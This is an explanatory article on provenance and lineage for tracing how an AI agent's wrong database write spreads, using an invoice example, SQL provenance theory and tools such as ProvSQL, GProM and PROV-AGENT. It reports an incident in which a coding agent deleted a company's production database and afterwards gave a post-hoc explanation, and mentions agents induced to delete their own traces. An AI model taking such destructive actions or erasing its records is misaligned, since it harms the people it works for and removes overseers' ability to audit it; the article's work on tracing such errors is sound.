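# Tracing how an AI agent's errors spread through interconnected data systems

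## How one wrong write spreads, and what a provenance record is

Data provenance, also called lineage, is a record of the data, steps and actors that produced a piece of data. Databases and scientific workflow systems have long kept such records so that people can check a result, repeat it, or find the source of a mistake. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, and some agents can now write to databases, files and mailboxes that other software reads. When an agent writes a wrong value, ordinary programs copy it, include it in totals and act on it, often before anyone has checked it. People can then use provenance records to trace how far the value spread.

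A small example contains most of the difficulties. An accounting table holds three invoices.

| Invoice | Customer | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| i1 | A | 400 |
| i2 | A | 700 |
| i3 | B | 900 |

An AI agent working on the accounts changes i2 to 7,000. That night a scheduled job copies the table to a data warehouse (a separate database for reporting) and totals the invoices by customer, so A's total is 7,400 instead of 1,100. A credit service reads the totals and puts every customer above 5,000 on hold. In the morning a second agent reads the hold list, writes a summary in a shared document and emails A.

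The first agent made its change through a tool call, which is one request by an agent to outside software, with its arguments and its result. The arguments here were an invoice number and an amount, and the result was presumably an ordinary success message, since 7,000 is a valid amount for an invoice. The nightly job then added correctly, the credit service applied its rule, and the second agent summarised the list it found. Each of the three would pass a test on its own. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026), a position paper, criticises AI auditing in general for checking components in isolation and so missing the harms that come from their combination.

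*Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (Zhang, 2026) applies dependability engineering's terms for these stages to agents. A fault is the cause of an error, an error is a deviation in a system's internal state, and a failure is a deviation in the service that people receive. Here, the mistaken tool call is the fault, the 7,000 in the table is the error, and the hold on A's account is a failure. The error and the failure are in different systems, run by different people.

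Suppose A phones to complain. The clerk starts with the email and must trace it back to the hold, the total, the warehouse copy, and finally i2 and the tool call that changed it. This is backward tracing, which goes from a wrong result to its possible sources. Forward tracing goes from a wrong action to everything that derives from it. The affected set is all the data and outside effects that forward tracing reaches from a given action. Here it has six members: the new value of i2, its copy in the warehouse, A's total, A's hold, the summary and the email. Nobody has complained about the summary, and people may still be reading it.

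### Entities, activities and agents

A program can follow such chains only if the systems along the way describe them in the same terms. PROV, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), provides a shared vocabulary. Its data model, defined in *PROV-DM* (2013), has three core classes. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a table row or an email. An activity occurs over a period of time and uses, changes or produces entities, as the nightly copy does. An agent bears some form of responsibility for an activity, for an entity's existence or for another agent's activity.

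Three relations do most of the work: an activity "used" an entity, an entity "wasGeneratedBy" an activity, and an activity "wasAssociatedWith" an agent. In PROV's own notation, with one more relation for the value that disappeared, the bad write looks like this:

```
used(update1, i2_v1)
wasGeneratedBy(i2_v2, update1)
wasInvalidatedBy(i2_v1, update1)
wasAssociatedWith(update1, agent1)
```

Invoice i2 appears as two entities because the amount is one of its fixed aspects. W3C gives the example of a traffic light, where the green light and the red light that follows it are different entities even though the lamp is the same. If the record had a single node called "i2", an investigator couldn't tell a report that used the 700 from one that used the 7,000.

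PROV's "agent" is much wider than "AI agent". It covers people, organisations and any running software, so the nightly job and the credit service are PROV agents, and so is the accountant who set the first AI agent to work. A further relation, "actedOnBehalfOf", links the AI agent to that accountant, who keeps some responsibility for the outcome. (Extensions such as PROV-AGENT fit an AI agent's own steps into the scheme.)

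The whole example then comes down to six activities.

| Activity | Used | Generated | Associated with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update of i2 | i2 at 700 | i2 at 7,000 | First AI agent |
| Nightly copy | i1, i2 at 7,000, i3 | Warehouse rows w1, w2, w3 | Nightly job |
| Totalling | w1, w2, w3 | A's total (7,400), B's total (900) | Nightly job |
| Credit check | Both totals | Hold on A | Credit service |
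| Writing the summary | Hold on A | Summary | Second AI agent |
| Sending the email | Hold on A | Email to A | Second AI agent |

A provenance graph is a provenance record drawn as a network, with data, steps and actors as nodes and dependencies as links. The "used" and "wasGeneratedBy" links both point back in time, so backward tracing follows them and forward tracing follows them in reverse.

Reading dependencies straight off the table can include correct data in the trace. The nightly copy used all three invoices and generated all three warehouse rows. If each output of an activity counts as depending on each of its inputs, then B's row depends on i2, and so does B's total. Forward tracing then returns nine items instead of six, and the three extra ones (w1, w3 and B's total) are correct. In an example from W3C's document, a painter mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas,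 so the painting does not derive from that paint even though the painter used it. PROV therefore has a separate relation, "wasDerivedFrom". Derivation requires a chain of use and generation, but the earlier entity must also have influenced the later one. PROV does not specify how to establish that influence.

With derivation links in hand, the affected set has a short definition. Write x → y when y derives from x, and x →* y when some chain of zero or more such steps leads from x to y. For an action a,

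Aff(a) = { y : x →* y for some x that a generated }.

A missing link makes this set too small and a spurious one makes it too large.

### Why a log is not provenance

Most agent software already keeps a log. But even a complete log, made by merging the logs of every system in the example, would not be enough to trace how the error spread.

| Time | Actor | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 16:02 | First agent | Updates invoice i2 |
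| 16:03 | First agent | Updates B's postal address |
| 01:00 | Nightly job | Copies invoices to the warehouse |
| 01:04 | Nightly job | Writes totals |
| 06:00 | Credit service | Writes hold list |
| 09:14 | Second agent | Reads hold list |
| 09:15 | Second agent | Reads calendar |
| 09:16 | Second agent | Writes summary |
| 09:17 | Second agent | Emails A |

Every line is true, but the order of the lines does not establish that one event depends on another. The address change comes one minute after the bad write and is unrelated to it, while the email comes seventeen hours after and depends on it. Order can only rule dependencies out, since no event can depend on a later one. *AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem within a single agent's log, where a call may reuse something from many steps earlier and neighbouring calls may be unrelated.

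Their prototype tries to recover the missing links after the fact. It extracts identifying strings, such as file names, storage identifiers and web addresses, from each tool's response, and adds a link when the arguments of a later call mention one of them. Looser matches, such as a value or query term that appears in both, count only as candidates. A language model may then propose changes to the graph, which the system keeps distinguishable from the exact matches. On a physics task about a hypothetical hydrogen atom, the rebuilt graph showed dependencies that were not apparent from the sequence of calls. Several independent quantities fed one intermediate constant, which then fed two separate energy calculations.

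It is not yet known how often the rebuilt links are correct. Wu and colleagues annotated 10 agent runs by hand, with 234 true dependency links, and called their first results promising, with a full evaluation under way. A loose match could produce a false link in the invoice example, because the number 900 is both B's invoice and B's total, and could be many other things. The method can also use only the logs it receives. The first agent's log ends with a successful update and does not include the nightly job.

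Zhang draws the stricter conclusion that systems should record dependencies where the work happens. Only the database can report which version of a row a query read, and if it doesn't, no later analysis can recover that information. Zhang also wants the data system to write the record and the agent to be unable to alter it, because people can induce agents to delete their own traces.

Even in a log with good links, it matters what each link means. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trace as making the pieces of an agent's run available for inspection, and provenance as adding the typed relations among them. It also separates what influenced an outcome from what supports it, since a false item in an agent's memory can lead to an action without being evidence for anything. The 7,000 led to the hold on A in this way, although nothing A actually owes justifies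 the hold. Checking whether a decision was sound therefore requires the support links, while tracing damage requires the influence links, however bad the evidence was. Wang and colleagues found no benchmark in their catalogue that evaluates the complete chain.

### Loud failures and silent ones

Some agent errors need no tracing. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. According to *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026), the agent (Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6) was doing a routine task in a test environment when it hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. The deletion took about nine seconds and disrupted the business for 30 hours; Railway later restored the data. The founder, Jeremy Crane,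 was watching from his computer, and *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) reports that texts began to arrive on his phone as systems went down. Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), includes the single request that deleted the volume.

Crane also asked the agent to explain itself, and it replied contritely that it had guessed. That answer is not provenance either, because a model generated it after the event, in response to an accusation, and it may not match what led to the deletion. The request that Railway printed is much better evidence.

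The invoice error gives no such sign. The table accepts 7,000, and a check that compares the warehouse with the accounting table finds no mismatch because the value was copied exactly. Zhang calls the failures of agents on data systems "often silent", meaning that the operation runs and the output looks plausible, but the claim or action that follows has no support.

Measurements of silent damage exist mainly for documents. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested 19 language models on long simulated editing jobs in 52 professional domains. The frontier models of that spring, including Claude Opus 4.6, had corrupted an average of 25% of document content after 20 interactions. The errors were sparse but severe, and they compounded. A few months later, *DocOps* (2026) found that agents made edits that looked right locally but broke formulas, validation rules or protected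 reference content elsewhere in the file. The agents' most common weakness was accepting output that looked right without testing whether it still worked. Newer models may well do better, and neither benchmark measures how often agents put wrong values into live databases, but the results suggest that an agent's bad write may not be obvious.

### Four questions

Someone who finds a wrong value or distrusts an action should be able to learn from the record what the error affected, where it came from, which action caused it, and what people can still repair.

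Forward tracing finds what the error affected, and it is still needed after someone has corrected the source. In Zhang's running example, an agent reports that 343 accounts were reachable from a given account during March. On 10 March somebody corrects a data-loading error, and later a fraud report reuses the saved answer. The correction changes the database but not the saved answer, and without lineage nothing marks that answer as possibly stale. A result can also depend on rows that it does not contain. If the first agent had instead turned a genuine 7,000 into 700, A would be missing from the hold list, and there would be no entry to start tracing from.

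Backward tracing finds an error's origin, as far back as the record goes. In the invoice example, it easily reaches the tool call. But why the agent chose 7,000 depends on what the model had read beforehand, which an ordinary database doesn't record.

A path is not enough to answer the third question, because it shows only what could have contributed to A's hold. For example, invoice i1 is also upstream of the hold, but i1 is correct.

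Repair depends on what was affected. Zhang warns that a rollback that restores the database, but not the caches, files and services an agent touched, is less complete than it appears. Staff can set i2 back to 700, rerun the nightly job, lift the hold and rewrite the summary. But A has already received the email, so they can only send another.

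## Tracing a wrong value through database queries and updates

A record that links every output of the nightly job to every input marks B's total as affected even though it is correct, but databases allow more precise tracing. SQL, the standard language for database queries, has a small number of basic operations, each with an exact effect on rows. A program can therefore take a query and the rows it read and work out which of those rows contributed to each row of the result.

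### Lineage in a data warehouse

An early method came from Cui and Widom, in *Practical Lineage Tracing in Data Warehouses* (2000). They studied views, which are tables whose contents come from a stored query. The table of totals could be a view with this definition:

```
SELECT customer, SUM(amount) FROM invoices GROUP BY customer
```

Cui and Widom define lineage for one operation at a time. The lineage of a result row is the largest set of input rows for which running the operation on that set alone gives exactly that result row and every row in the set contributes to it. For A's total, the set is {i1, i2}. With i3 added, the operation would also give a row for B, and with i2 alone, the total would be 7,000. An invoice for 0 would also belong to A's lineage, even though it leaves the total unchanged, because the set has to be the largest one. In a query with several operations, an input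 row belongs to the lineage of the final result if it contributes to an intermediate row that contributes to that result.

The system needs no annotations on the rows to find all this. It runs a second query, with the customer from the result row as an extra condition:

```
SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE customer = 'A'
```

One such query is enough for any view that joins tables, filters the rows and then groups them once. (A join combines rows from two tables that agree on some column.) Tracing the credit hold takes two steps because the hold depends on a total. The first step goes from the hold to A's total, and the second goes from the total to the invoices. The system must therefore either store the totals or recompute them.

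The tracing query reads the invoices' current values. Suppose a clerk sets i2 back to 700 and an auditor then asks where the 7,400 came from. The query returns 400 and 700, which add up to only 1,100. Cui and Widom faced a similar problem with warehouses whose sources were out of reach or no longer matched the warehouse's contents. They dealt with this by storing extra tables in the warehouse, in the extreme case a copy of all the source data.

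### Why a row is there, and where its values came from

Lineage lists rows without distinguishing those that are necessary for the result from those that aren't. A second table shows the difference.

| Row | Customer | Manager |
|---|---|---|
| m1 | A | Ruiz |
| m2 | B | Okafor |

Somebody wants to know which managers have a customer with an invoice above 300:

```
SELECT DISTINCT m.manager
FROM invoices i JOIN managers m ON i.customer = m.customer
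WHERE i.amount > 300
```

The result contains Ruiz and Okafor. The lineage of Ruiz's row is {m1, i1, i2}, so tracing forward from the bad write to i2 reaches that row. But m1 and i1 alone would have put Ruiz in the result.

*Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) introduced why-provenance, which keeps such alternatives separate. A witness is a set of input rows sufficient for a given result row to appear. Adding any irrelevant row to a witness gives another witness, so a large database can have exponentially many. Why-provenance keeps a much smaller set of witnesses, which a program can calculate from the query, and every other witness contains one of these. The why-provenance of Ruiz's row is {{m1, i1}, {m1, i2}}.

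The same paper defined where-provenance, which traces a copied value to the cell it came from. The name "Ruiz" in the result comes from the manager cell of m1, and the 7,000 in the warehouse comes from the amount cell of i2. Where-provenance can show that some results are unaffected even though they share a row with the error. For example, a list of customer names copied from the invoices is unaffected because the agent changed only the amount. But where-provenance misses two kinds of error. The query computed the 7,400, so that number has no source cell. A wrong amount can also let a row through a filter without being copied into the result. The name "A" on the hold list was copied faithfully from a correct cell, but it should not be on the list.

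Both kinds also depend on how the query is written. *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) gives an example of two queries that return the same rows from any database, although the second adds an unnecessary join of a table with itself. For one result row, the first query gives only the witness {t}, while the second gives {t} and {t, t′}. Keeping only the minimal witnesses, those that contain no smaller witness, removes this difference. An AI agent that writes its own SQL may word the same question differently from one run to the next, so a comparison of two runs should use minimal witnesses.

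### Provenance as algebra

How-provenance also records how input rows combined. *Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) assigns each input row a token, a symbol such as i1, and each result row an expression made from tokens. Multiplication shows that rows were used together, and addition separates alternative ways of deriving the result.

| Operation | Expression for the result row |
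|---|---|
| Join | Product of the expressions of the two joined rows |
| Union, or dropping columns | Sum over all rows that become the same row |
| Filter | The row's expression times 1 if it passes, times 0 if it fails |

A row with the expression 0 is not in the result. For the managers query, the join first gives three rows.

| Customer | Amount | Manager | Expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | Ruiz | i1·m1 |
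| A | 7,000 | Ruiz | i2·m1 |
| B | 900 | Okafor | i3·m2 |

All three pass the filter, so each expression stays as it is. Dropping every column except the manager merges the first two rows, and the result is

Ruiz: i1·m1 + i2·m1
Okafor: i3·m2

These expressions obey the laws of a commutative semiring, which is a set with two operations, + and ·, and two elements, 0 and 1. Both operations are associative and commutative, 0 is neutral for addition and 1 for multiplication, multiplication distributes over addition, and anything times 0 is 0. Green and colleagues proved that these are exactly the laws that make certain standard query rewritings safe, such as joining before or after a union. The laws don't include a·a = a, so a needless self-join still changes the expression.

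An investigator can use one stored expression to answer several questions by substituting different values for its tokens. If every token is 1 and the operations are ordinary arithmetic, Ruiz's expression gives 2, the number of times the name would appear if the query didn't remove duplicates. If the tokens are "true" or "false", with + meaning "or" and · meaning "and", the expression shows whether the row still has support from trusted rows. Ruiz stays in the result if only i2 is marked false, because i1·m1 is still true, but is removed if m1 is false. Green and colleagues proved that evaluating the stored expression always gives the same answer as rerunning the query on rows with those values attached.

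A plain list of source rows doesn't show how they were combined to produce a result. In the paper's example, two result rows both have the lineage {r, s}, but their expressions are 2r² + rs and 2s² + rs. If r turns out to be wrong, the first row has no derivation left, while the second can still be derived from s alone.

To sort the rows affected by an agent's bad write, a program could set the token of every row the agent wrote to 0 (false) and evaluate each downstream row's expression. Rows whose expressions are still true have at least one derivation without the agent. However, setting a token to 0 deletes the row, and the agent's invoice needs correcting rather than deleting. The filter has already been evaluated on 7,000 and replaced by 1, so the expression doesn't show whether 700 would have passed. If the agent had instead lowered an amount and the row had failed the filter, the row's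 expression would be 0 and its token would not appear in the result.

### Totals and thresholds

A semiring expression for each row isn't enough to trace a sum. A's total could be 7,400, 7,000 or 400, depending on which invoices count. A record of the total for every combination of invoices doubles in size with each added invoice, so with 30 invoices it would have more than a billion entries.

Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen (2011), in *Provenance for Aggregate Queries*, avoided this by annotating the number as well as the row. They write each contribution as a token attached to a value with the sign ⊗. A's total is then

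i1⊗400 + i2⊗7000

and the formula grows only in step with the data. The rules for ⊗ resemble those for multiplying a vector by a number. Among them are 1⊗x = x, 0⊗x = 0 and (j + k)⊗x = j⊗x + k⊗x. With both tokens at 1 the formula gives 7,400, and setting i2 to 0 leaves 400. To correct the invoice rather than delete it, one can replace the 7,000 in the formula with 700, which gives 1,100.

The tokens in a sum have to stand for counts. If they were only true or false, 1 + 1 would equal 1, and the third rule would make x + x equal x, which is correct for a maximum but wrong for a sum. The method covers sums, products, minima and maxima, none of which depend on the order of the inputs.

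The next step in the example compares the total with 5,000. While the tokens have no values, nobody can tell whether the comparison is true. Amsterdamer and colleagues therefore keep the comparison itself as a new token, which later queries can use like any other. The expression for the hold on A would contain

[i1⊗400 + i2⊗7000 > 5000]

and it can be tested under different assumptions.

| Change | A's total | Hold on A |
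|---|---|---|
| None | 7,400 | Yes |
| Remove i1 | 7,000 | Yes |
| Remove i2 | 400 | No |
| Set i2 back to 700 | 1,100 | No |

Lineage lists both i1 and i2 as sources of the hold, while this formula distinguishes between them. (Some systems turn such tests into a score for each row's share in a result.) The formula can do this only if the credit check is a query in a system that carries the formula along with the data. In the example, a separate credit service reads the computed number, 7,400, without the formula.

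### Which statement wrote this version of the row

So far, i2 has been a symbol with no history. To trace the wrong invoice to the agent, an investigator also has to know which command produced the present version of i2. Databases group commands into transactions, whose changes take effect together or not at all. A transaction commits when its changes become final.

Arab, Gawlick and colleagues (2016), in *Reenactment for Read-Committed Snapshot Isolation*, record this history inside the expression. They wrap a row's token in a marker for each operation that touched it: I for insert, U for update, D for delete and C for commit. Each marker carries the transaction and a version number that stands for the time. Leaving out the row identifier that each marker also has, the expression for i2 could be

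C[T9,31]( U[T9,30]( C[T1,6]( I[T1,2]( x2 ) ) ) )

The expression is read from the inside out. Transaction T1 inserted the row and committed, and T9, the transaction that the agent's tool call started, later updated it and committed. The markers are part of the expression, so they can pass through joins and unions with the row, and a row in a later result can carry the identity of the transaction that wrote its source.

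A database doesn't have to build these expressions during normal work. Arab and colleagues compute them afterwards by a technique they call reenactment, which replays an old update as a query. It needs an audit log, which lists past SQL commands and their times, and "time travel", which is the ability to query a table as it was at an earlier moment. Suppose the audit log contains the agent's command:

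```
UPDATE invoices SET amount = 7000 WHERE id = 'i2'
```

The reenactment query returns the same table that the update produced, without changing anything:

```
SELECT id, customer,
  CASE WHEN id = 'i2' THEN 7000 ELSE amount END AS amount
FROM invoices AS OF '16:02'
```

The last line fetches the invoices as they stood when the update began. The CASE line returns 7,000 for the row that the update matched and the old amount for the others. Arab and colleagues implemented this in a system called GProM, which then adds columns for the earlier version of each row and a true-or-false column for each update in the transaction. For i2, these columns would show that the amount had been 700 and that the agent's statement changed it. The 7,000 has no source in the database because it is a constant in the command. If the agent had written `amount = amount * 10`, the wrong value would have derived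 from the old one.

Reenactment matters most when several transactions run at once. In an example from Arab and colleagues, an administrator promotes an engineer to architect and raises the employee's bonus from $1,000 to $2,000. Meanwhile, a colleague's transaction gives every engineer an extra $500. That transaction can't see the uncommitted promotion, so the new architect also gets the $500. Each command is correct, and running the transactions one after the other would never reproduce the error. The provenance shows that the extra bonus came from the earlier version of the employee's row. Two AI agents that write to the same tables could make the same kind of mistake without anything unusual appearing in either agent's log.

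*Debugging Transactions and Tracking their Provenance with Reenactment* (Niu, Arab and colleagues, 2017) describes a debugger built on this method. The debugger shows the tables before and after each command of a past transaction, and users can click a row version to see the graph of versions it came from. They can also change or remove a command and see what the transaction would have done.

All of this requires that the log and the old versions still exist. Many databases can keep both, though doing so slows them somewhat and takes more storage, and someone has to turn this on before the error happens. Zhang notes that the state an agent read may no longer exist when a checker wants to repeat the operation.

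### When a deletion adds a row

Suppose the agent deletes invoice i3 by mistake. That night a job lists customers without open invoices, perhaps so that staff can close their accounts:

```
SELECT customer FROM managers
EXCEPT
SELECT customer FROM invoices
```

B is now on the list. Tracing backward from B's entry leads only to m2, which is correct. The invoice that should have kept B off the list is not in the result. Tracing forward from i3 also finds nothing, because no row in the result was derived from it.

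B can stay on the saved list even after i3 is restored. A program that maintains saved results might store the rows behind each result and flag the result when any of those rows changes. For this list, it would check m2, find it unchanged and leave B in place. Zhang proposes labeling a saved answer fresh only when that is certain, and otherwise possibly stale or undecidable. For this query, checking the rows behind the stored entries isn't enough to justify the label "fresh".

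The semiring expressions above have the same limitation, because Green and colleagues defined them only for positive queries, which join, filter, merge and drop columns but never subtract. Removing an input row from a positive query can only remove results, but in a query with EXCEPT, NOT IN or NOT EXISTS it can also add them.

The simplest safe approach is to treat the list as depending on the whole invoices table, so that a change to any invoice flags it. But in a busy company, the list would be flagged nearly all the time. A more exact option is to recompute the list from the changes. Cui and Widom describe warehouses that log insertions and deletions in each source table and run a prepared query over them to update a view. Such a query would find that deleting i3 adds B to the list and that restoring i3 removes B. But this works only for views registered with the warehouse, not for an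 answer that an agent once obtained and pasted into a document.

Other systems extend the algebra with a form of subtraction called monus, written ⊖. For true-or-false values, a ⊖ b is true when a is true and b is false. For counts, it is subtraction that stops at zero. B's expression is then m2 ⊖ i3. Monus alone doesn't help after the deletion, because removing i3 from the database leaves m2 ⊖ 0, which is m2.

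The expression becomes useful if the system keeps deleted rows. ProvSQL, an extension to the PostgreSQL database, can do so. As ProvSQL's *Data-Modification Tracking* describes, each command that changes a tracked table gets its own token, and a separate table stores the command's text, its user and its time. A deleted row stays in the table with the deletion's token subtracted from its expression. If d is the token of the agent's DELETE, the row for i3 becomes i3 ⊖ d, and B's entry on the list becomes

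m2 ⊖ (i3 ⊖ d)

When all three tokens are 1, the bracket is 0 and B is on the list. Setting d to 0, as if the agent had never deleted anything, changes the bracket to 1 and removes B. The expression for B's entry now includes the agent's command, so we can trace from either one to the other.

Researchers haven't settled how subtraction should behave in general. Suppose a row occurs three times in one table and once in the table subtracted from it. Monus leaves two copies. The definition that Amsterdamer and colleagues derived from their work on totals leaves none, because it drops every row that occurs in the second table. They thought their definition was probably not the definitive one. Another proposal allows negative counts. For the list of customers, monus and Amsterdamer and colleagues' definition agree, but a query that counts duplicates could get a different provenance under each.

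People also need to ask why a row is missing from a result. For example, A would be missing from the hold list if the agent had cut a genuine 7,000 to 700. Why-not provenance explains a missing row by showing how each possible way of deriving it failed. *Optimizing Provenance Computations* (2017) describes how GProM does this for queries in Datalog, a language that expresses queries as logical rules. GProM turns a request about a missing row into a program that computes the links of a provenance graph, then translates that program into SQL. For A, the explanation would be that the hold list requires a total above 5,000 and A's is only 1,100.

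Such an explanation still has to be combined with the history of changes. In the case of the deleted invoice, B doesn't count as a customer with open invoices because the table has no invoice for B. But adding any invoice for B would have changed that, including countless invoices that never existed. Only the record of updates shows that i3 existed and that an agent deleted it.

Niu and colleagues describe a case where the history alone explains a missing row. Alice has $50 in checking and $30 in savings. Two withdrawals run at the same time, $70 from checking and $40 from savings. Each transaction checks the combined balance and should write an overdraft record if that balance is below zero. But each uses the other account's old balance, so one computes −$20 + $30 = $10 and the other computes $50 − $10 = $40. Neither writes a record, although the accounts end at −$20 and −$10. The debugger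 shows that the second transaction used a checking balance of $50 instead of −$20.

### Code the database cannot trace through

Many databases let users add their own functions, written in Python or another language, and call them from SQL. The provenance system can track such a function's inputs and output but not what happens inside it. Often this does no harm. If a function converts one invoice's amount to euros, the result depends on that invoice whatever the code does, so the row's expression is still right.

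Tracing can miss a dependency when a function reads data that the query doesn't pass to it. Suppose a query on the managers table calls a function that looks up a customer's invoices and returns a risk score. The score for A depends on i2, but the query used only m1, so tracing forward from the bad write would miss the score. When a function takes in a whole table and returns many rows, tracing can instead include rows that the error didn't affect, because without further information the only safe assumption is that every output row depends on every input row.

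Developers can narrow the search by declaring what a piece of code does, for example that it handles each row separately. Cui and Widom (2003), in *Lineage tracing for general data warehouse transformations*, designed tracing procedures that use such properties when they are known but also work without them. If a declaration is wrong, the trace will be wrong too.

Even some ordinary SQL is opaque to current tools. A running total is an example.

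| Invoice | Amount | Running total | Provenance in ProvSQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| i1 | 400 | 400 | i1 |
| i2 | 7,000 | 7,400 | i2 |
| i3 | 900 | 8,300 | i3 |

The last running total includes the agent's 7,000, but its provenance is only i3. According to ProvSQL's *Querying with Provenance*, queries with any window function (the type of SQL function that includes running totals and ranks) run with a warning, and each row carries only the provenance of its own input row. Converting a total to a plain number also discards that number's provenance, and users must do this conversion before removing duplicates from a list of totals.

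### What current systems cover

ProvSQL and GProM together offer most of what this section describes. ProvSQL attaches tokens to rows in advance. Once a user turns on tracking for a table, ProvSQL rewrites each query that reads the table and adds a provenance column to the result. GProM instead sits between the user and the database and computes provenance on request.

| | ProvSQL | GProM |
|---|---|---|
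| Database | PostgreSQL | Several, through plugins |
| Results of queries | How- and where-provenance | How-, why- and why-not provenance |
| Totals | Sums, counts, averages, minima, maxima | (not compared here) |
| Updates | Token for each INSERT, UPDATE or DELETE | Reenactment of past transactions |
| Needed beforehand | Tracking on the tables concerned | Audit log and old versions of tables |

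*ProvSQL* (2025) describes the system as supporting the full relational algebra, including difference, on tables with duplicate rows. *A DBMS-independent approach for capturing provenance polynomials through query rewriting* (2025) found that ProvSQL handled only some kinds of subquery. Its documentation now lists many more, including NOT IN and NOT EXISTS. ProvSQL also accounts for absent rows in one case. If a query keeps only the groups whose total passes a threshold, the groups that fail stay in the output with a provenance of zero. A hold list written this way would still have a row for A after the agent had wrongly lowered A's invoice, which would give the investigator a starting point. The older system Perm, also for PostgreSQL, handles user-defined functions and offers why- and where-provenance.

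ProvSQL traces the nightly copy correctly if the invoices and the warehouse table are in the same database and both have tracking on. Each copied row then keeps the provenance of its source row. The warehouse row w2 depends on i2, but w1, w3 and B's total don't, so the affected set now leaves out these three correct items, which the coarser record had included. If the target table has no tracking, ProvSQL warns the user and the copy has no link to its source.

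Its tracking of updates is less mature. ProvSQL's *Data Modification Tracking* calls the feature experimental, both in the operations it supports and in its speed, and it is off by default. Some unsupported query constructs raise an error, but others may lead to incorrect provenance, and an investigator who relied on that record could overlook part of the damage.

After an agent's error, the choice between GProM and ProvSQL may depend on what the company had already switched on. If it kept an audit log and old versions of the data, GProM can reconstruct the bad update even if nobody planned for provenance. It can also export the provenance of a query's result in a PROV format. ProvSQL only has records from after tracking was turned on. Both tools can trace an error only as far as a command, its time and the database account that ran it. If several AI agents share one account, the account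 name won't show which of them ran the command.

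## Recording an agent's steps in the same graph as the data

For the wrong invoice, the database's record ends at transaction T9 and the account that ran it. To find out which AI agent was behind T9 and what it had read before it chose 7,000, an investigator needs a record of the agent's steps that connects to the database's record. Scientists faced a similar problem earlier because their results often come from a chain of separate programs, so they built provenance tracking into the software that runs such chains.

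### The recipe and the run

A scientific workflow is a set of computing steps in which the output of one step feeds the next. *Provenance for Computational Tasks* (Freire, Koop and colleagues, 2008) describes one that reads a CT scan file, extracts a surface and draws it on the screen. The survey distinguishes two kinds of record. Prospective provenance specifies the steps and how they connect. Retrospective provenance is the log of a particular run, with each step's inputs and outputs, the user, and the start and end times. If the scanner later turns out to be defective, researchers can follow the data dependencies from the scan file and discount the results that rely on it.

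A workflow system can record both, because it holds the workflow's definition and also runs it. Many dependencies are therefore known before the run begins, and the log only has to add which files passed between the steps. But the system records only what its wrapper around each program declares, so it misses a dependency on, for example, a temporary file that the wrapper doesn't mention.

The nightly job in the invoice example is a workflow of this kind, since it copies and then totals every night. The first agent has no recipe. For the same task, it might search a mailbox, open two attachments and then update i2 one day, and update i2 at once the next. Because an agent can choose its steps as it goes, *K-Dense BYOK* (2026), which describes an open-source AI research assistant, has the record follow those choices. A log of the run is still possible, since retrospective provenance doesn't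 need a recipe, but the dependencies that the recipe used to supply must come from somewhere else.

One response is to give the agent a fixed recipe. In *Semantic Provenance and Policy-Aware Explanations for Agentic Coding Systems*, Aryan and Ekaputra (2026) make a coding agent follow a process diagram in which it tests the code, analyses the errors, applies a fix and tests again. Each logged action carries the identifier of its place in the diagram. This suits agents whose loop can be drawn in advance. However, each action links to the one just before it, which records only their order. To estimate an action's impact, a query finds later actions that used the same file, so two actions that merely read the same price list would count as related.

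In 15 test runs of one small coding task, Aryan and Ekaputra's agent always succeeded, and their queries typically took 13 to 31 milliseconds on small graphs. They haven't yet tested whether the queries return the right answers.

### PROV-AGENT's classes

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) leaves the agent free to choose its steps and extends W3C's PROV to record those steps in the same graph as ordinary workflow tasks. It takes some terms from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

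| Class | In the invoice example |
|---|---|
| AIAgent | The first agent |
| AgentTool | One run of the tool that updates an invoice |
| AIModelInvocation | The model call that chose the update |
| AIModel | The model's name, provider and settings |
| Prompt | The text that the model received |
| ResponseData | The model's output, with the request to set i2 to 7,000 |
| Task | The nightly copy, the totalling |
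| DomainData | i2, the warehouse rows, A's total |

AIAgent is a kind of PROV agent. The tool runs, model calls and tasks are activities, and the prompts, responses and domain data are entities. PROV-AGENT also has classes for where a task ran and how much computing it used. Since everything remains ordinary PROV, the new records attach to the ones from the original example, where `update1` was the bad write:

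```
used(invocation1, prompt1)
wasGeneratedBy(response1, invocation1)
wasAttributedTo(response1, agent1)
wasInformedBy(update1, invocation1)
wasGeneratedBy(i2_v2, update1)
```

The "wasInformedBy" relation links two activities when something passed from one to the other, without naming what passed. Backward tracing from the 7,000 used to stop at `update1` and `agent1`. It can now continue to the model call, the response and the prompt. (It reaches the whole prompt, whichever part of it the model drew on.)

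### Capturing a run with Flowcept

Souza and colleagues added these classes to Flowcept, open-source software that collects provenance from scripts, workflow tools and storage systems while they run. To record a tool, a developer puts a decorator above it. A decorator is a line of Python that adds behaviour to a function without changing the function's own code. The invoice tool would look like this:

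```
@mcp.tool()
@flowcept_agent_tool
def update_invoice(invoice_id, amount):
    ...
```

Each time the agent calls the tool, Flowcept creates an AgentTool activity and saves the arguments as "used" and the return value as "generated". FlowceptLLM, a separate wrapper around the language model, saves each prompt and response, along with the model's provider, name and settings, such as temperature (which controls how random the output is).

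Flowcept's storage is simpler than the list of classes suggests. Its *Data Schemas* describes only two types of record, Workflow and Task, which hold the agent's identifier, the prompts and other data, and the identifiers of related records. In the version that Souza and colleagues describe, Flowcept saves only the agent's identifier and name. If somebody had changed the agent's tools the day before the bad write, that record wouldn't show it, although the classes allow version information.

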